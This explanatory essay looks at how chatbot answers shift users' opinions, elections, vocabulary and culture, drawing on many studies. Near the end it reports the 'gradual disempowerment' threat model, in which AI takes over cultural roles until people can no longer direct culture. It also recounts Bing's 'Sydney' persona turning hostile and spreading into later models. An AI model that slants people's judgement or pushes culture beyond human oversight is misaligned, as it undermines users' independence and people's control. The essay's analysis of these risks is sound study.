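In August 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he used AI tools such as ChatGPT quite often, if only for a second opinion. *AI in government?* (Danh, 2025) quotes examples of his questions: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" After critics objected, his spokesperson said he did not put sensitive information into the tools, according to UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT*.

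That reply addresses secrecy but not influence. Suppose a minister asks what other countries have done about hospital waiting lists, and the chatbot describes three English-speaking countries because its training text covers them most. Every sentence could be true, yet the cabinet might never consider a policy that worked in Portugal. If the omission changed the chance of adopting a policy by one percentage point in a country of ten million people, the expected number of people affected would be 100,000. Survey experiments, which average over ordinary readers, would not detect this.

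Kristersson's account doesn't show that anything like this happened. He named no decision that an answer changed, and nobody has published the answers he received. A prime minister also hears from civil servants, party colleagues and opponents, any of whom might bring up Portugal. Asking whether to think the complete opposite is a fairly good way to use a chatbot, because it draws out objections that colleagues may be too polite to raise. It would be more worrying if his advisers, his officials and the opposition had all put the question to the same model.

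### Help, and the loss of judgement

Not all of this influence is harmful. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, an AI reduced false beliefs by arguing from facts, even when people thought it was human. Most conversations in Anthropic's sample had no meaningful potential for harm, and many people who ask a chatbot for help with a difficult letter will send a better one.

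One way to separate help from harm is to ask whether the person would still approve of the influence if they knew what the answer had left out and how the chatbot had arrived at it. The woman writing about the strike might be happy to learn that the chatbot had tidied her sentences, but much less happy to learn that it had supplied her opinion of the union. Approval at the time is a weaker test, because users in Anthropic's ratings liked the risky conversations more than the average one. Asking later works better for the drafted messages, which people regretted, but it fails for false beliefs because someone who has been misled is usually still content.

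Sharma and colleagues judge deference and the loss of skills by their results. On their account, deferring to a doctor is fine if the treatment serves what the patient considers her own interests. Losing a skill is fine if it doesn't affect how well a person sees the world or acts on her values, as when people with GPS forget how to navigate by the stars. This standard rightly lets people delegate a great deal, but it also implies that someone who asked an AI about every decision in her life would have lost nothing, as long as the answers were always true and suited her values.

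Many people would say that a woman who relies on a chatbot's view of her marriage, and has stopped forming her own, has lost her independence. One practical reason to agree is that she couldn't tell if the answers got worse, because she has nothing to compare them with. A navigator with a broken GPS, by contrast, soon sees that the coast is in the wrong place. The woman needs to keep enough judgement to catch a bad answer, and she needs more of it when mistakes are harder to see. Checking the spelling of a letter takes very little judgement, while checking advice about whether to leave her husband takes a lot.

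Designers can help people keep using their own judgment, for example by having the chatbot ask what the user thinks before it answers, or give the strongest reason against its own advice. But a person who wants to know whether a message sounds rude may reasonably be annoyed to get a question back. Sharma and colleagues make an exception for people in acute crisis, because getting to safety comes first and a chatbot that stopped to explore their values could do harm.

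## How small effects add up across many users

When the woman in the port city asks a chatbot about her brother's strike, a slanted answer might move her opinion by a thirtieth of a standard deviation. Neither she nor a researcher studying her could detect a shift that small. If a million people ask about the strike, their shifts may add up or cancel out, depending mostly on whether they go in the same direction.

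### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Suppose N people each estimate some quantity, such as the chance that the hospital's drug works. Person i's judgement is

xᵢ = t + b + eᵢ.

Here t is the truth, b is the common bias, which shifts everyone's judgement in the same direction, and eᵢ is person i's own error. The individual errors are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The crowd's average judgement is t + b plus the average of the individual errors, which has a typical size of σ/√N.

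With a million people and σ = 1, the average of the individual errors has a typical size of 0.001. Averaging does not reduce the common bias b, so a bias of 0.034 is 34 times larger than that average. The bias is larger in any crowd of more than about 865 people.

Having several AI systems to choose from only partly cancels out their biases, because there are so few of them. Suppose five systems have independent biases of typical size s. If each has a fifth of the users, the average bias across all users is typically s/√5, or about 0.45s. If one system has 60 per cent of the users and the others have 10 per cent each, the average bias is typically about 0.63s.

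The harm from a common bias also depends on what the chatbot replaces, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out about persuasive AI. Suppose half a city reads a newspaper that shifts opinions 0.2 to the left, and the other half reads one that shifts them 0.2 to the right. Everyone then switches to a chatbot that shifts opinions 0.03 to the left. Each reader is less biased than before, but the city's average opinion is now off by 0.03, whereas the newspapers' shifts had cancelled out. The smaller individual bias is better for a patient choosing a treatment, but the shift in the average could change the result of a close referendum.

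Questions about values may have no agreed truth t. In that case, researchers can still measure how far a chatbot moves people from what they would otherwise have thought, but not whether the move was a mistake.

### An election with ten million voters

Suppose a country has 10 million voters and 40 per cent of them ask chatbots about an election. If the answers move one per cent of those 4 million voters to the same candidate, 40,000 people change their vote. If they all switch from one leading candidate to the other, the gap between the two changes by 80,000 votes, or 0.8 per cent of the total.

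In the election experiments that Vanguard reported, participants' opinions in the US shifted by almost four points, and about one person in 25 changed their stated vote. In Canada and Poland, opinions shifted by up to ten points, and about one in ten changed theirs. However, a one-point change in opinion need not mean that one person in a hundred votes differently, and David Rand, a senior author of the studies, cautions that stated intentions are not actual votes.

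The larger uncertainty is whether people would move in the same direction. The magnitudes in these calculations come from an eight-week field experiment that gave each person arguments against their prior view, so it measured only the size of the effect. If 55 per cent of the 40,000 moved one way and 45 per cent the other, the net change would be only 4,000. Shu and colleagues' history summaries did move readers in the same direction on average, but that experiment tested one model on two events.

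How many people are exposed is also uncertain. CITP Blog cites surveys in which 8 to 40 per cent of US adults had used AI for election information, depending on how the question was asked. The example uses the top of that range, but the surveys may leave out AI summaries in search engines, which 65 per cent of Americans report seeing at least sometimes.

### Whether different models lean the same way

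Different models often lean the same way on political questionnaires. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) placed every model it tested in the economically left and socially libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, a standard set of political questions. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that larger models trained to follow instructions mostly fell in the same quarter. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), nine models all leaned the same way on 8 of 24 issues, but did not all agree on the other 16. If each model had picked a side by tossing a coin, all nine would have agreed on about one issue in 256.

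Models that lean the same way can still differ greatly in how far they lean. The Western Journal's *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal* gives figures from a test the Post published in June 2026:

| Chatbot | Left-leaning answers | Right-leaning answers |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80% | 3% |
| Claude | 43% | 0% |
| Grok | 40% | 33% |
| Gemini | 7% | 0% |

The Western Journal is a partisan outlet, and its headline fits ChatGPT much better than Gemini, which gave balanced answers 93 per cent of the time.

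The lean also depends on the task. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models politically balanced sets of news articles to summarize. Most of the models over-represented right-leaning content, and centrist views were under-represented. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) asked two American and two Chinese models for neutral summaries of 1,018 news reports. All four showed the same pattern, in which some kinds of summary were closer to right-leaning coverage and others to left-leaning coverage. A model's score on a political questionnaire is therefore a poor predictor of the b in its news summaries.

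Products built on these models can push in opposite directions. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes a study by the research studio Convovo that required chatbots to recommend one candidate in each of nearly 500 races in the 2026 midterms. Grok 4.7 recommended Republicans in 92 per cent of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended Democrats in 97 per cent. The researchers used the developer interface, and the consumer versions of both chatbots declined to answer the same question.

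Most of Grok's Republican lean seems to have come from its web searches. According to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92%, GPT chose Democrats*, the lead researcher repeated the test on 30 races with search turned off. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24, while Grok made no choice in 27 and chose Democrats in the other three. Two models with similar leanings can therefore give opposite advice if they look up different things.

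Personalization cancels some of the bias common to the answers all users get. In the Princeton audit, ChatGPT's memory moved answers 0.11 standard deviations towards the Democrats for Democratic users and 0.08 towards the Republicans for Republican users, though the Republican shift could have been chance. With equal numbers of Democratic and Republican users, the average answer would move by only 0.015, but the answers the two groups get would be 0.19 further apart. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) cites a study from Brazil in which many models' answers also moved towards users' declared ideology.

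The effects may not fully cancel out. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports that the Princeton researchers repeated their audit a week after the midterms. They asked ChatGPT whom users should have voted for, given a priority such as the cost of childcare. It named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, and most of those 34 favoured Democrats. The pull towards each user's own party was slightly weaker than before, at 0.08 standard deviations, and no longer statistically clear.

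These measurements are unlikely to stay valid for long. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with scripted users who differed only in their political identity. It concluded that each system has its own political alignment, which depends on the user and can change between versions.

### How often people ask, and how long the answers matter

A slant in a chatbot's answers about elections affects only people who ask about elections. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, used AI classifiers to sort 4.3 million public conversations with chatbots from 2023 to 2025. Political content, defined broadly enough to include help with government forms, appeared in 3.9 per cent of them. In WildChat, the largest of the three collections in the study, 3.3 per cent of conversations were political and 4.8 per cent of those concerned elections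 and voting, or about one conversation in 630 overall.

Most political requests were practical. About 65 per cent of the political messages asked for information or an explanation, and another 25 per cent asked for help with writing or documents. Only 9 per cent expressed an opinion or argued. A slant in the AI's answers can have little effect when someone wants a tax form translated, but it can have more when they ask what a new law will do.

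These collections are not a representative sample of users, and even a small share of a very large number can matter. Zu cites OpenAI's figure of 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in July 2025. If one in a thousand concerned an election, that would be 18 million a week. Use is also becoming routine. *Tailored to you* cites surveys in which around a quarter of US adults and over half of UK adults reported using AI daily.

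The effect of a single conversation fades with time. According to Rand, in remarks carried by Vanguard, about half the persuasive effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI persuaders won donations, but about four and a half months later, people who had talked to the AI were not detectably more generous than others when offered a new chance to give. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), however, reports lasting changes in how immoral people considered certain acts and how severely they would punish them. It suggests that the effects of an AI's tailored arguments may last longer.

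The table shows how much the election example depends on these assumptions. It assumes that 40 per cent of an effect remains after a month.

| Assumptions | Net number of votes changed |
|---|---|
| 40% of voters exposed, all shifts in one direction | 40,000 |
| The same, but the conversations took place a month before the vote | 16,000 |
| 8% of voters exposed, all shifts in one direction | 8,000 |
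| 8% exposed, a month before the vote, shifts split 55 to 45 | 320 |

Repetition would offset some of the fading. If each monthly answer adds one point and 40 per cent of the accumulated effect remains by the next, the total settles at 1.67 points just after an answer and 0.67 just before the next. Regular use would then sustain a small bias, but the bias would not grow indefinitely.

### What pushes back

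Voters also hear from newspapers, relatives and rival campaigns, which can undo a shift even if nobody knows a chatbot caused it. But nobody is likely to try to counter a shift this small, because an ordinary poll can't reliably detect it. Moving 40,000 of 10 million voters changes a candidate's share by 0.4 percentage points, while a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points.

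People may rely on chatbots most where other sources are scarcest. Zu found that political content made up 4.0 per cent of WildChat conversations in authoritarian or unfree countries and 3.1 per cent in democratic or free ones. People in unfree countries may be turning to AI because other news is censored or hard to get. Zu cautions, though, that this is only a correlation and that chatbot users in those countries may be unusually interested in politics.

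Campaigners can also push back by changing the web pages that chatbots search. *VoteGEO-Bench* (2026) tests how such changes affect which candidates appear in AI answers. The efforts of opposing sides may cancel out if both do this equally well, but if one side is better at it, every chatbot that searches those pages could acquire the same bias.

A single company's decision can change the answers all its users get at once. Before the midterms, ChatGPT cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information, in its answers to 78 per cent of the Princeton audit's questions asking for voting advice. When the audit was repeated a week after the election, ChatGPT cited Democracy Works in none of its answers to those questions.

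### Whose soft power it would be

If AI moves millions of people in one direction without forcing or paying them, it might seem to have soft power. Joseph Nye, who coined the term, described it as "the ability to obtain preferred outcomes by attraction rather than coercion or payment" (quoted in *The Concept of Soft Power and AI*, E-International Relations).

Chatbots certainly attract people, who return because they find the answers useful. Attraction doesn't require a policy, since a teenager may fall in love with American films that no government made to win her over. But "preferred outcomes" implies that somebody wants something. The E-International Relations article quotes the new definition ChatGPT gave when asked for one, "passive magnetism". That would fit an AI without goals, but also almost any kind of influence.

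By Nye's definition, a system that doesn't steer has no soft power of its own, because it prefers no outcome, but its developer might have some. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if everyone had equal access to persuasive AI, the companies that build it could tilt public debates by deciding which positions it will argue for. A company that did this to win people over would have soft power in Nye's sense. A company that had never noticed its chatbot's slant would have influence but not soft power, because it hadn't sought the outcome.

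The economist Tyler Cowen thinks AI's soft power belongs to the West, and to the United States in particular. In Marginal Revolution's *Will American soft power triumph through AI?*, an extract from one of his columns, he argues that the leading models reflect Western ideas of rationality, objectivity and what counts as winning an argument, because they are trained mainly on Western text and come from San Francisco Bay Area companies with American corporate habits. He includes Chinese models because he thinks it highly likely that DeepSeek trained its models partly on the outputs of OpenAI's. Over time, he expects AI to nudge everyone's thinking in a Western direction. That shift could go further if later models learn from text that earlier ones helped to write.

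*The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) offers some support. Luther and Brown gave eight models, two of them from DeepSeek, a survey that researchers use to compare national cultures. When the prompt named no country, most came closest to the United States. When told to answer as people from a particular country would, seven of the eight moved closer to that country, but they had trouble matching Japan and China.

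Other results suggest that the American default is easy to change. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), naming the user's country made the answers of all three models tested more collectivist, by 0.5 to 1.2 standard deviations. Writing in the user's own language made Claude's answers less individualist but Gemini's more individualist. Evidence on Chinese models is mixed. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) cites some studies in which they scored higher on collectivism than American models and others in which they came closer to American values.

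Cowen answers evidence that models adapt by saying that a chatbot will take on a Buddhist persona if asked, but that treating a religion as an item on a menu is itself a Western approach. This makes his claim hard to refute, since both adapting and failing to adapt would support it. Surveys of values also don't test his claim about argument. A better test might give models and people from several countries the same pairs of arguments, one based on statistics and the other on precedent or the judgement of elders, and compare which argument each group rates as stronger.

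Even if Cowen is right about the models, the United States has not necessarily gained power. If its government later wanted people abroad to think differently, it would have to get developers to change the models. Without that ability, the country would only be benefiting from luck. *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026) raises another difficulty. In this experiment, US adults debated with identical models that they believed came from different countries, and the supposed origin did not affect how far the models persuaded them. If that holds elsewhere, people are responding to the arguments rather than the appeal of the country behind them, and Western habits of thought could spread just as well through a Chinese chatbot.

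## How AI output changes language and culture over time

A chatbot's slant can outlast the chatbot if people repeat it in text that trains the next one. OpenAI's early GPT models, for example, used the word "delve" far more often than people did. Suppose a scientist asks a model to polish her abstract, and it changes "examine" to "delve into". She publishes the abstract. A colleague reads it and says "delve" in a talk, and a developer later collects the abstract and the talk's transcript as examples of human language. The next model learns from them that scientists often use "delve", even though nobody was trying to spread the word and neither model had to steer.

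Language models now process enough text for the first half of this loop to matter. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 15 million biomedical abstracts that implies language models processed at least 13.5 per cent of the abstracts from 2024. The models often change more than an occasional word. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), one model's edits changed the mix of words in people's essays nearly three times as much as human revisions did.

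*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a case in which one AI's output seems to have affected how later AIs behave. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes called itself Sydney and became moody, defensive or hostile. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the character entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, will now behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and companies usually modify their public models to prevent this behavior.

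### A toy model of drift

Put people's average opinion on a 100-point scale, and let x be its distance from where it started. Suppose each new model learns from current human text but leans b points further in one direction, and people then move a fraction w of the way towards its answers. Opinion moves by w × b each round:

next x = x + w × b.

With w = 0.1 and b = 2 points, opinion moves 0.2 points per round and 10 points after 50 rounds. If a new generation of models each year counts as one round, the 10-point shift takes 50 years, and a survey would be unlikely to detect any single year's change.

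Retraining keeps the drift going. If everyone used the first model forever, it would stay 2 points from the original opinion, and people could move at most 2 points before they agreed with it. Instead, each new model starts from people's current opinion and adds the same 2-point lean. Older text in the training data slows the drift. If people have shifted x points and a new model picks up only three-quarters of that shift, the model sits 0.75x + 2 points from the original opinion. The drift then stops at 8 points, where people and the model agree.

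People also learn from things that no model wrote, such as their wages, their neighbours and the side effects of their medicines. Suppose this independent evidence pulls opinion back by 5 per cent of the gap each round:

next x = x + w × b − 0.05x.

Opinion then levels off at 0.2 / 0.05 = 4 points, where the push equals the pull. It gets halfway there in about 14 rounds.

Even weak evidence therefore limits the drift, but people get much more evidence about some beliefs than others. Someone who is wrong about a bus timetable finds out when they next try to catch the bus, but no event will show people that they say "delve" too often or have come to care too little about equality.

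The toy model also assumes that every generation leans the same way. If each were equally likely to lean 2 points in either direction, the typical distance after 50 rounds would be only about 1.4 points, without any pull from evidence.

### When a belief locks in

In the version with independent evidence, opinion returns to its starting point once the models stop favoring one side. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) ask when a feedback loop would instead make people so certain of a belief that new evidence could hardly change their minds.

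Their formal model has one AI and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. In each round, everyone takes their own noisy measurement, and the AI exchanges beliefs with each person. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated certainty at face value, and 0.5 means counting it for half.

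The trouble comes from double counting. A woman tells the AI what she thinks, the AI includes this in its own estimate, and she then treats that estimate as independent evidence. Let q be the certainty that each person claims, measured as one divided by the variance. The AI adds up N − 1 such reports at weight λ₁, and she takes on the result at weight λ₂. One trip around the loop therefore turns q into

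(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ × q,

plus the certainty that comes from new measurements. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the recycled certainty grows exponentially. Certainty from real measurements grows much more slowly, so new evidence soon counts for almost nothing.

Qiu and colleagues prove that people's estimates settle on the truth with probability 1 if the product is 1 or less, and with probability 0 if it is greater than 1. In simulations with a product of 1.1, every run ended at a false value.

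With 100 people and one AI, lock-in happens when both weights exceed 0.1. With a million people, weights above 0.001 would be enough. But these thresholds are this low only if the AI becomes more certain with every person it hears from. If it averaged a million people's beliefs without adding up their certainty, λ₁ would be one in a million. Lock-in would then require λ₂ to be greater than 1, meaning people would have to trust the AI's beliefs more than their own. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to trust each report less as the group grows.

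The theorem counts any estimate other than the exact truth as false. If people's errors are independent, the group may lock in an average of many early measurements, which could be quite accurate. The proof shows that errors can become permanent, but they need not be large.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. One hundred copies played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debate forum, for example on whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an expert who gave them a summary of everyone's views. On all four topics, opinions clustered near one end of the scale. However, the same model played every person, following instructions about how far to trust the expert, and no new evidence was introduced. The simulation therefore resembles the toy model without the 5 per cent pull.

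For evidence about real users, they analysed about 838,000 conversations from WildChat. They measured the variety of ideas in people's messages about morality, politics and religion, and checked whether the trend changed slope each time the site switched to a new version of GPT. By their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches. Over the whole period, though, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, the estimated effect of updates on variety was negative on all six measures, but statistically significant on only two.

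A change in trend at the date of an update is better evidence of a model's influence than a steady trend, because most other influences change gradually. But a new version may also change what people use a chatbot for, and a request for help isn't a statement of belief. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. The data can't show that models caused the drops by learning from users' earlier messages.

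### AI words in unscripted speech

A rise in the use of "delve" in writing may only mean that people are pasting in chatbot output. They can't do that in spontaneous conversation, so researchers have looked for AI vocabulary in speech.

The largest study is *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), whose data have since been extended to April 2026. It analysed 824,634 podcast episodes, after using software to remove monologues and scripted shows. To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, it used a mix of other words that GPT models do not favour, chosen so that their combined use closely followed that of "delve" before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The table shows how far the actual use of "delve" differed from this estimate.

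| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all topics | +9% | −35% |

The rise in words favoured by GPT models was statistically significant in science and technology podcasts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 22 to 63 per cent. It narrowly missed significance in education podcasts, and use of the words fell slightly in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words the models favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly so. When the researchers repeated the analysis using false, earlier release dates for ChatGPT, they found no such effect.

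This is fairly strong evidence that ChatGPT's release caused the change, although it doesn't come from a randomized experiment. The evidence also doesn't show how the words reached podcasters. A podcaster could have picked up "delve" from a chatbot, from an article that a chatbot had edited, or from another podcaster.

Yakura and colleagues therefore added a randomized experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game by text with an AI. For each object, the AI used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. When participants described the pictures aloud during the game, they used the AI's word 61 per cent of the time and the other word 17 per cent. They then spent three minutes on unrelated puzzles and described new pictures without the AI. They still used its word 58 per cent of the time and the other word 23 per cent. Only 15 participants had noticed anything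 about the AI's vocabulary.

The experiment shows that a short conversation with an AI can change the words people use, at least for several minutes. It does not show whether the effect lasts for months. The effect is about as large as the one people have on each other's vocabulary in conversation. The main difference is that a chatbot repeats the words it uses most to millions of people, rather than the few dozen a talkative friend influences.

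Other studies find similar changes but can't establish the cause:

- Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared 22.1 million words of podcast conversation from before and after 2022. On a weighted average, 20 words associated with AI became about 23 per cent more common, while their synonyms barely changed. But only five of the 20 rose significantly, "delve" was not one of them, and "realm" and "crucial" fell. "Align" may have risen because people were talking about aligning AI with human values.
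- Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, found words such as "significant" more often in both papers and talks at machine-learning conferences. Speakers often prepare talks in writing, so some of these words may have come straight from a chatbot.
- *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared news writing from 2020–2021 with that from 2023–2024. AI-associated words became more common in 26 languages and less common in 8, with an average rise of 15 per cent. Comparison words fell by 4.5 per cent on average.

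Anderson and colleagues point out that some AI-associated words were already becoming more popular before ChatGPT. Models may have learned this trend from people and then amplified it. That would still be influence, but people would have set its original direction.

### Why "delve" fell again

Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024. By then, journalists and social media users were mocking it as a sign of AI writing, and some speakers probably began to avoid it. OpenAI's models changed too. When Yakura and colleagues had later GPT versions edit text, the models used "delve" less than human writers did. The decline after the peak therefore had at least two possible causes, and the podcast data cannot separate them.

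People could push back against "delve" because they had noticed it. They are less likely to push back when a model uses "mug" more often than "cup", or consistently puts one consideration before another. Even in the podcasts, "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed popular after "delve" became less common.

Language does not become less varied just because more people use a few of the same words. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) argues that a claim of homogenization needs evidence that the alternatives are disappearing from speech and writing. Yakura and colleagues found no such decline in speech for words ChatGPT disfavours, so speakers seem to have added to their vocabulary without dropping much from it.

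Scientific writing has changed more. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) finds that plain words such as "good" and "happen" have declined. But it counts just over a thousand affected words among tens of millions of distinct ones, and concludes that the overall vocabulary is largely unchanged. This comparison understates the effect, because most distinct words in any large collection of text are extremely rare, and readers see "happen" much more often than the name of an obscure enzyme.

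Models also pick up their users' style. According to *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026), ChatGPT adapted to its users' use of common words about twice as much as they adapted to ChatGPT's. This makes a model's style less uniform across conversations. But the model normally returns to its own style with the next user, while a person who has picked up its words can pass them on to friends.

### Writing suggestions and American style

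An AI that suggests text as someone types influences the writing at every pause. In Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some participants, chosen at random, received suggestions from GPT-4o. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

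Agarwal and colleagues used software that scores how similar two texts are in meaning and style. The average similarity between essays by Indians and Americans rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. AI moved Indians' essays towards the way Americans write without AI more than it moved Americans' essays towards the way Indians do, though both shifts were small. A program that guessed the writer's country from the essay was right 90.6 per cent of the time without AI and 83.5 per cent with it. For the emails, which mention no food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent.

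One Indian participant who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Another, writing with AI, wrote a paragraph about family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth" that would suit almost any festival. There is much weaker evidence that people changed what they chose to write about. Christmas was the favourite festival of 12.5 per cent of Indian participants who wrote without AI and 13.9 per cent of those who wrote with it. Sushi appeared in three Indian essays written with AI and in none written without it.

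Because of the random assignment, the experiment shows that the suggestions made the essays more alike. Its statistical tests overstate the certainty of this result because they treat thousands of pairs of essays by the same 118 people as independent. The result is also less surprising given that GPT-4o's suggestions supplied about 53 per cent of the text in Indians' essays and 42 per cent in Americans', since texts that share an author tend to be similar. The experiment did not have participants write again without AI, so we can't tell whether their own style had changed.

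That matters less for the feedback loop than for the writers. If they publish the essays, a future model will learn from descriptions of Diwali that mention the goddess less often, whether or not anyone in India has forgotten her.

### How alike the models are

A writer who dislikes one assistant's style could try another, but this helps only if the other writes differently. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended questions, asking each question 50 times. Among the 25 models it reports in detail, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same question exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Similarity between different models' answers averaged 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

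High similarity scores are hard to interpret without knowing how alike people's answers would be. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison. They also found that the software rates many answers as similar just because they respond to the same question. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent still scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so answering the same question doesn't explain all of the similarity.

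In the best-known example of models giving similar answers, Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time form two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers and found one main metaphor instead of two. Rivers appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers, followed by many less common comparisons, including a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. Rivers are also an old human metaphor for time, so without human answers for comparison we can't tell whether models overuse it. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers.

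Neither paper measures whether people's own metaphors have become less varied. Similar models make that more likely, because their slants won't cancel out, but showing it would require a study of human writing.

### Go after superhuman engines

In the board game Go, human play became more inventive after machines overtook people. The program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016, and professionals soon began to study with engines stronger than any human. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measures the quality of 5.8 million moves played by professionals between 1950 and 2021 by comparing each with an engine's choice. After superhuman engines appeared, professionals made better decisions. They also played new moves more often, and these became associated with better play.

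Like the chess engine, Go engines steer only within the game, so they gain nothing if people copy their moves. They still had a large influence on human players, and that influence seems to have benefited the players.

This before-and-after comparison has no control group, so it shows a trend but can't establish what caused it. The timing makes engines a likely cause, but online play and better training could have contributed. More novelty also doesn't guarantee more variety among players at any one time, because a move that has never been played before can become common the following month.

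Go also differs from ordinary culture in ways that protect its players. Players who adopt a bad idea lose games, so independent evidence has much more weight than the 5 per cent it has in the toy model. Many of the strongest engines also learn by playing against themselves, so the habits of human players don't feed back into the next engine. By contrast, an essay about Diwali has no final score, and the next language model may well train on it.

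### Large models as a cultural technology

Go engines are tools that people learned from, and some researchers think we should see language models in the same way. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that treating these models mainly as intelligent agents is a mistake. It compares them to writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy, all of which let people use information that others have gathered.

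Such technologies work by compressing what people know. A price summarizes the needs and costs of thousands of buyers and sellers, none of whom has to understand the whole market. A language model does something similar with text. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application in effect draws on millions of earlier letter writers and the workers who rated the model's answers. Each summary leaves things out, which can do damage. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks watched a few key figures and paid little attention to the housing market, where the trouble was building.

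If this is right, an AI doesn't need goals of its own to transform a society. Farrell and colleagues credit print with helping to spread the ideas of the Enlightenment and the French Revolution but do not regard it as an agent, which implies that it had this effect without having goals. They also think that viewing models as cultural technologies implies a larger potential impact.

It is unclear whether AI models will make culture more uniform. Models are more accurate about what is common in their training data than about what is rare, which favours uniformity. The sociologist Max Weber had a similar worry about bureaucracy. But people could also build groups of models that represent different perspectives and have them debate one another, or use models to find connections that no individual would notice. John Stuart Mill hoped that markets would likewise expose people to other ways of life.

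On this view, the outcome depends on the institutions people build around the technology. Print acquired editors, peer review and libel laws, and markets acquired deposit insurance and securities regulators. People had to create all of these and keep revising them.

Farrell and colleagues' comparison depends on people continuing to supply new ideas. A printing press only spreads pamphlets, while people write them, choose which to print, and read them. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that future systems may be more like agents, but in early 2025 they judged existing systems to be very far from matching people's ability to discover truths and form new goals.

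### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI takes over all of those roles, people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture. They argue that this could happen through small improvements in AI, without any coordinated attempt by AI systems to seize power.

Their argument about culture borrows from evolution. Songs, recipes, customs and ideologies compete to spread, and until now all of them have needed people to carry them. This protected people in two ways. Practices that helped a community, such as a good way of settling disputes, tended to spread along with it, while those that did severe harm tended to disappear when the communities that held them failed. The protection was never complete, since ideologies have driven people to genocide, but even the worst ideologies needed enough living followers to survive.

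AI could weaken this protection as it takes over more of the writing, choosing and passing on of culture. People would have reasons to let this happen, because chatbots offer patience and affection that many people can't easily get elsewhere, and AI stories and songs are cheap and can suit individual tastes. As AI systems did more of the selecting, culture would shift towards whatever is easy for them to understand and transmit. Kulveit and colleagues give Sydney as a small early example of this.

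In the paper's milder scenario, human culture thrives but matters less. The paper compares this to Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, while their communities remain marginal in modern states. In the extreme scenario, most culture passes between AI systems, people can no longer understand or direct it, and an ideology hostile to humans could spread without human followers.

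Several objections bear on whether this is likely, and Kulveit and colleagues answer some of them directly.

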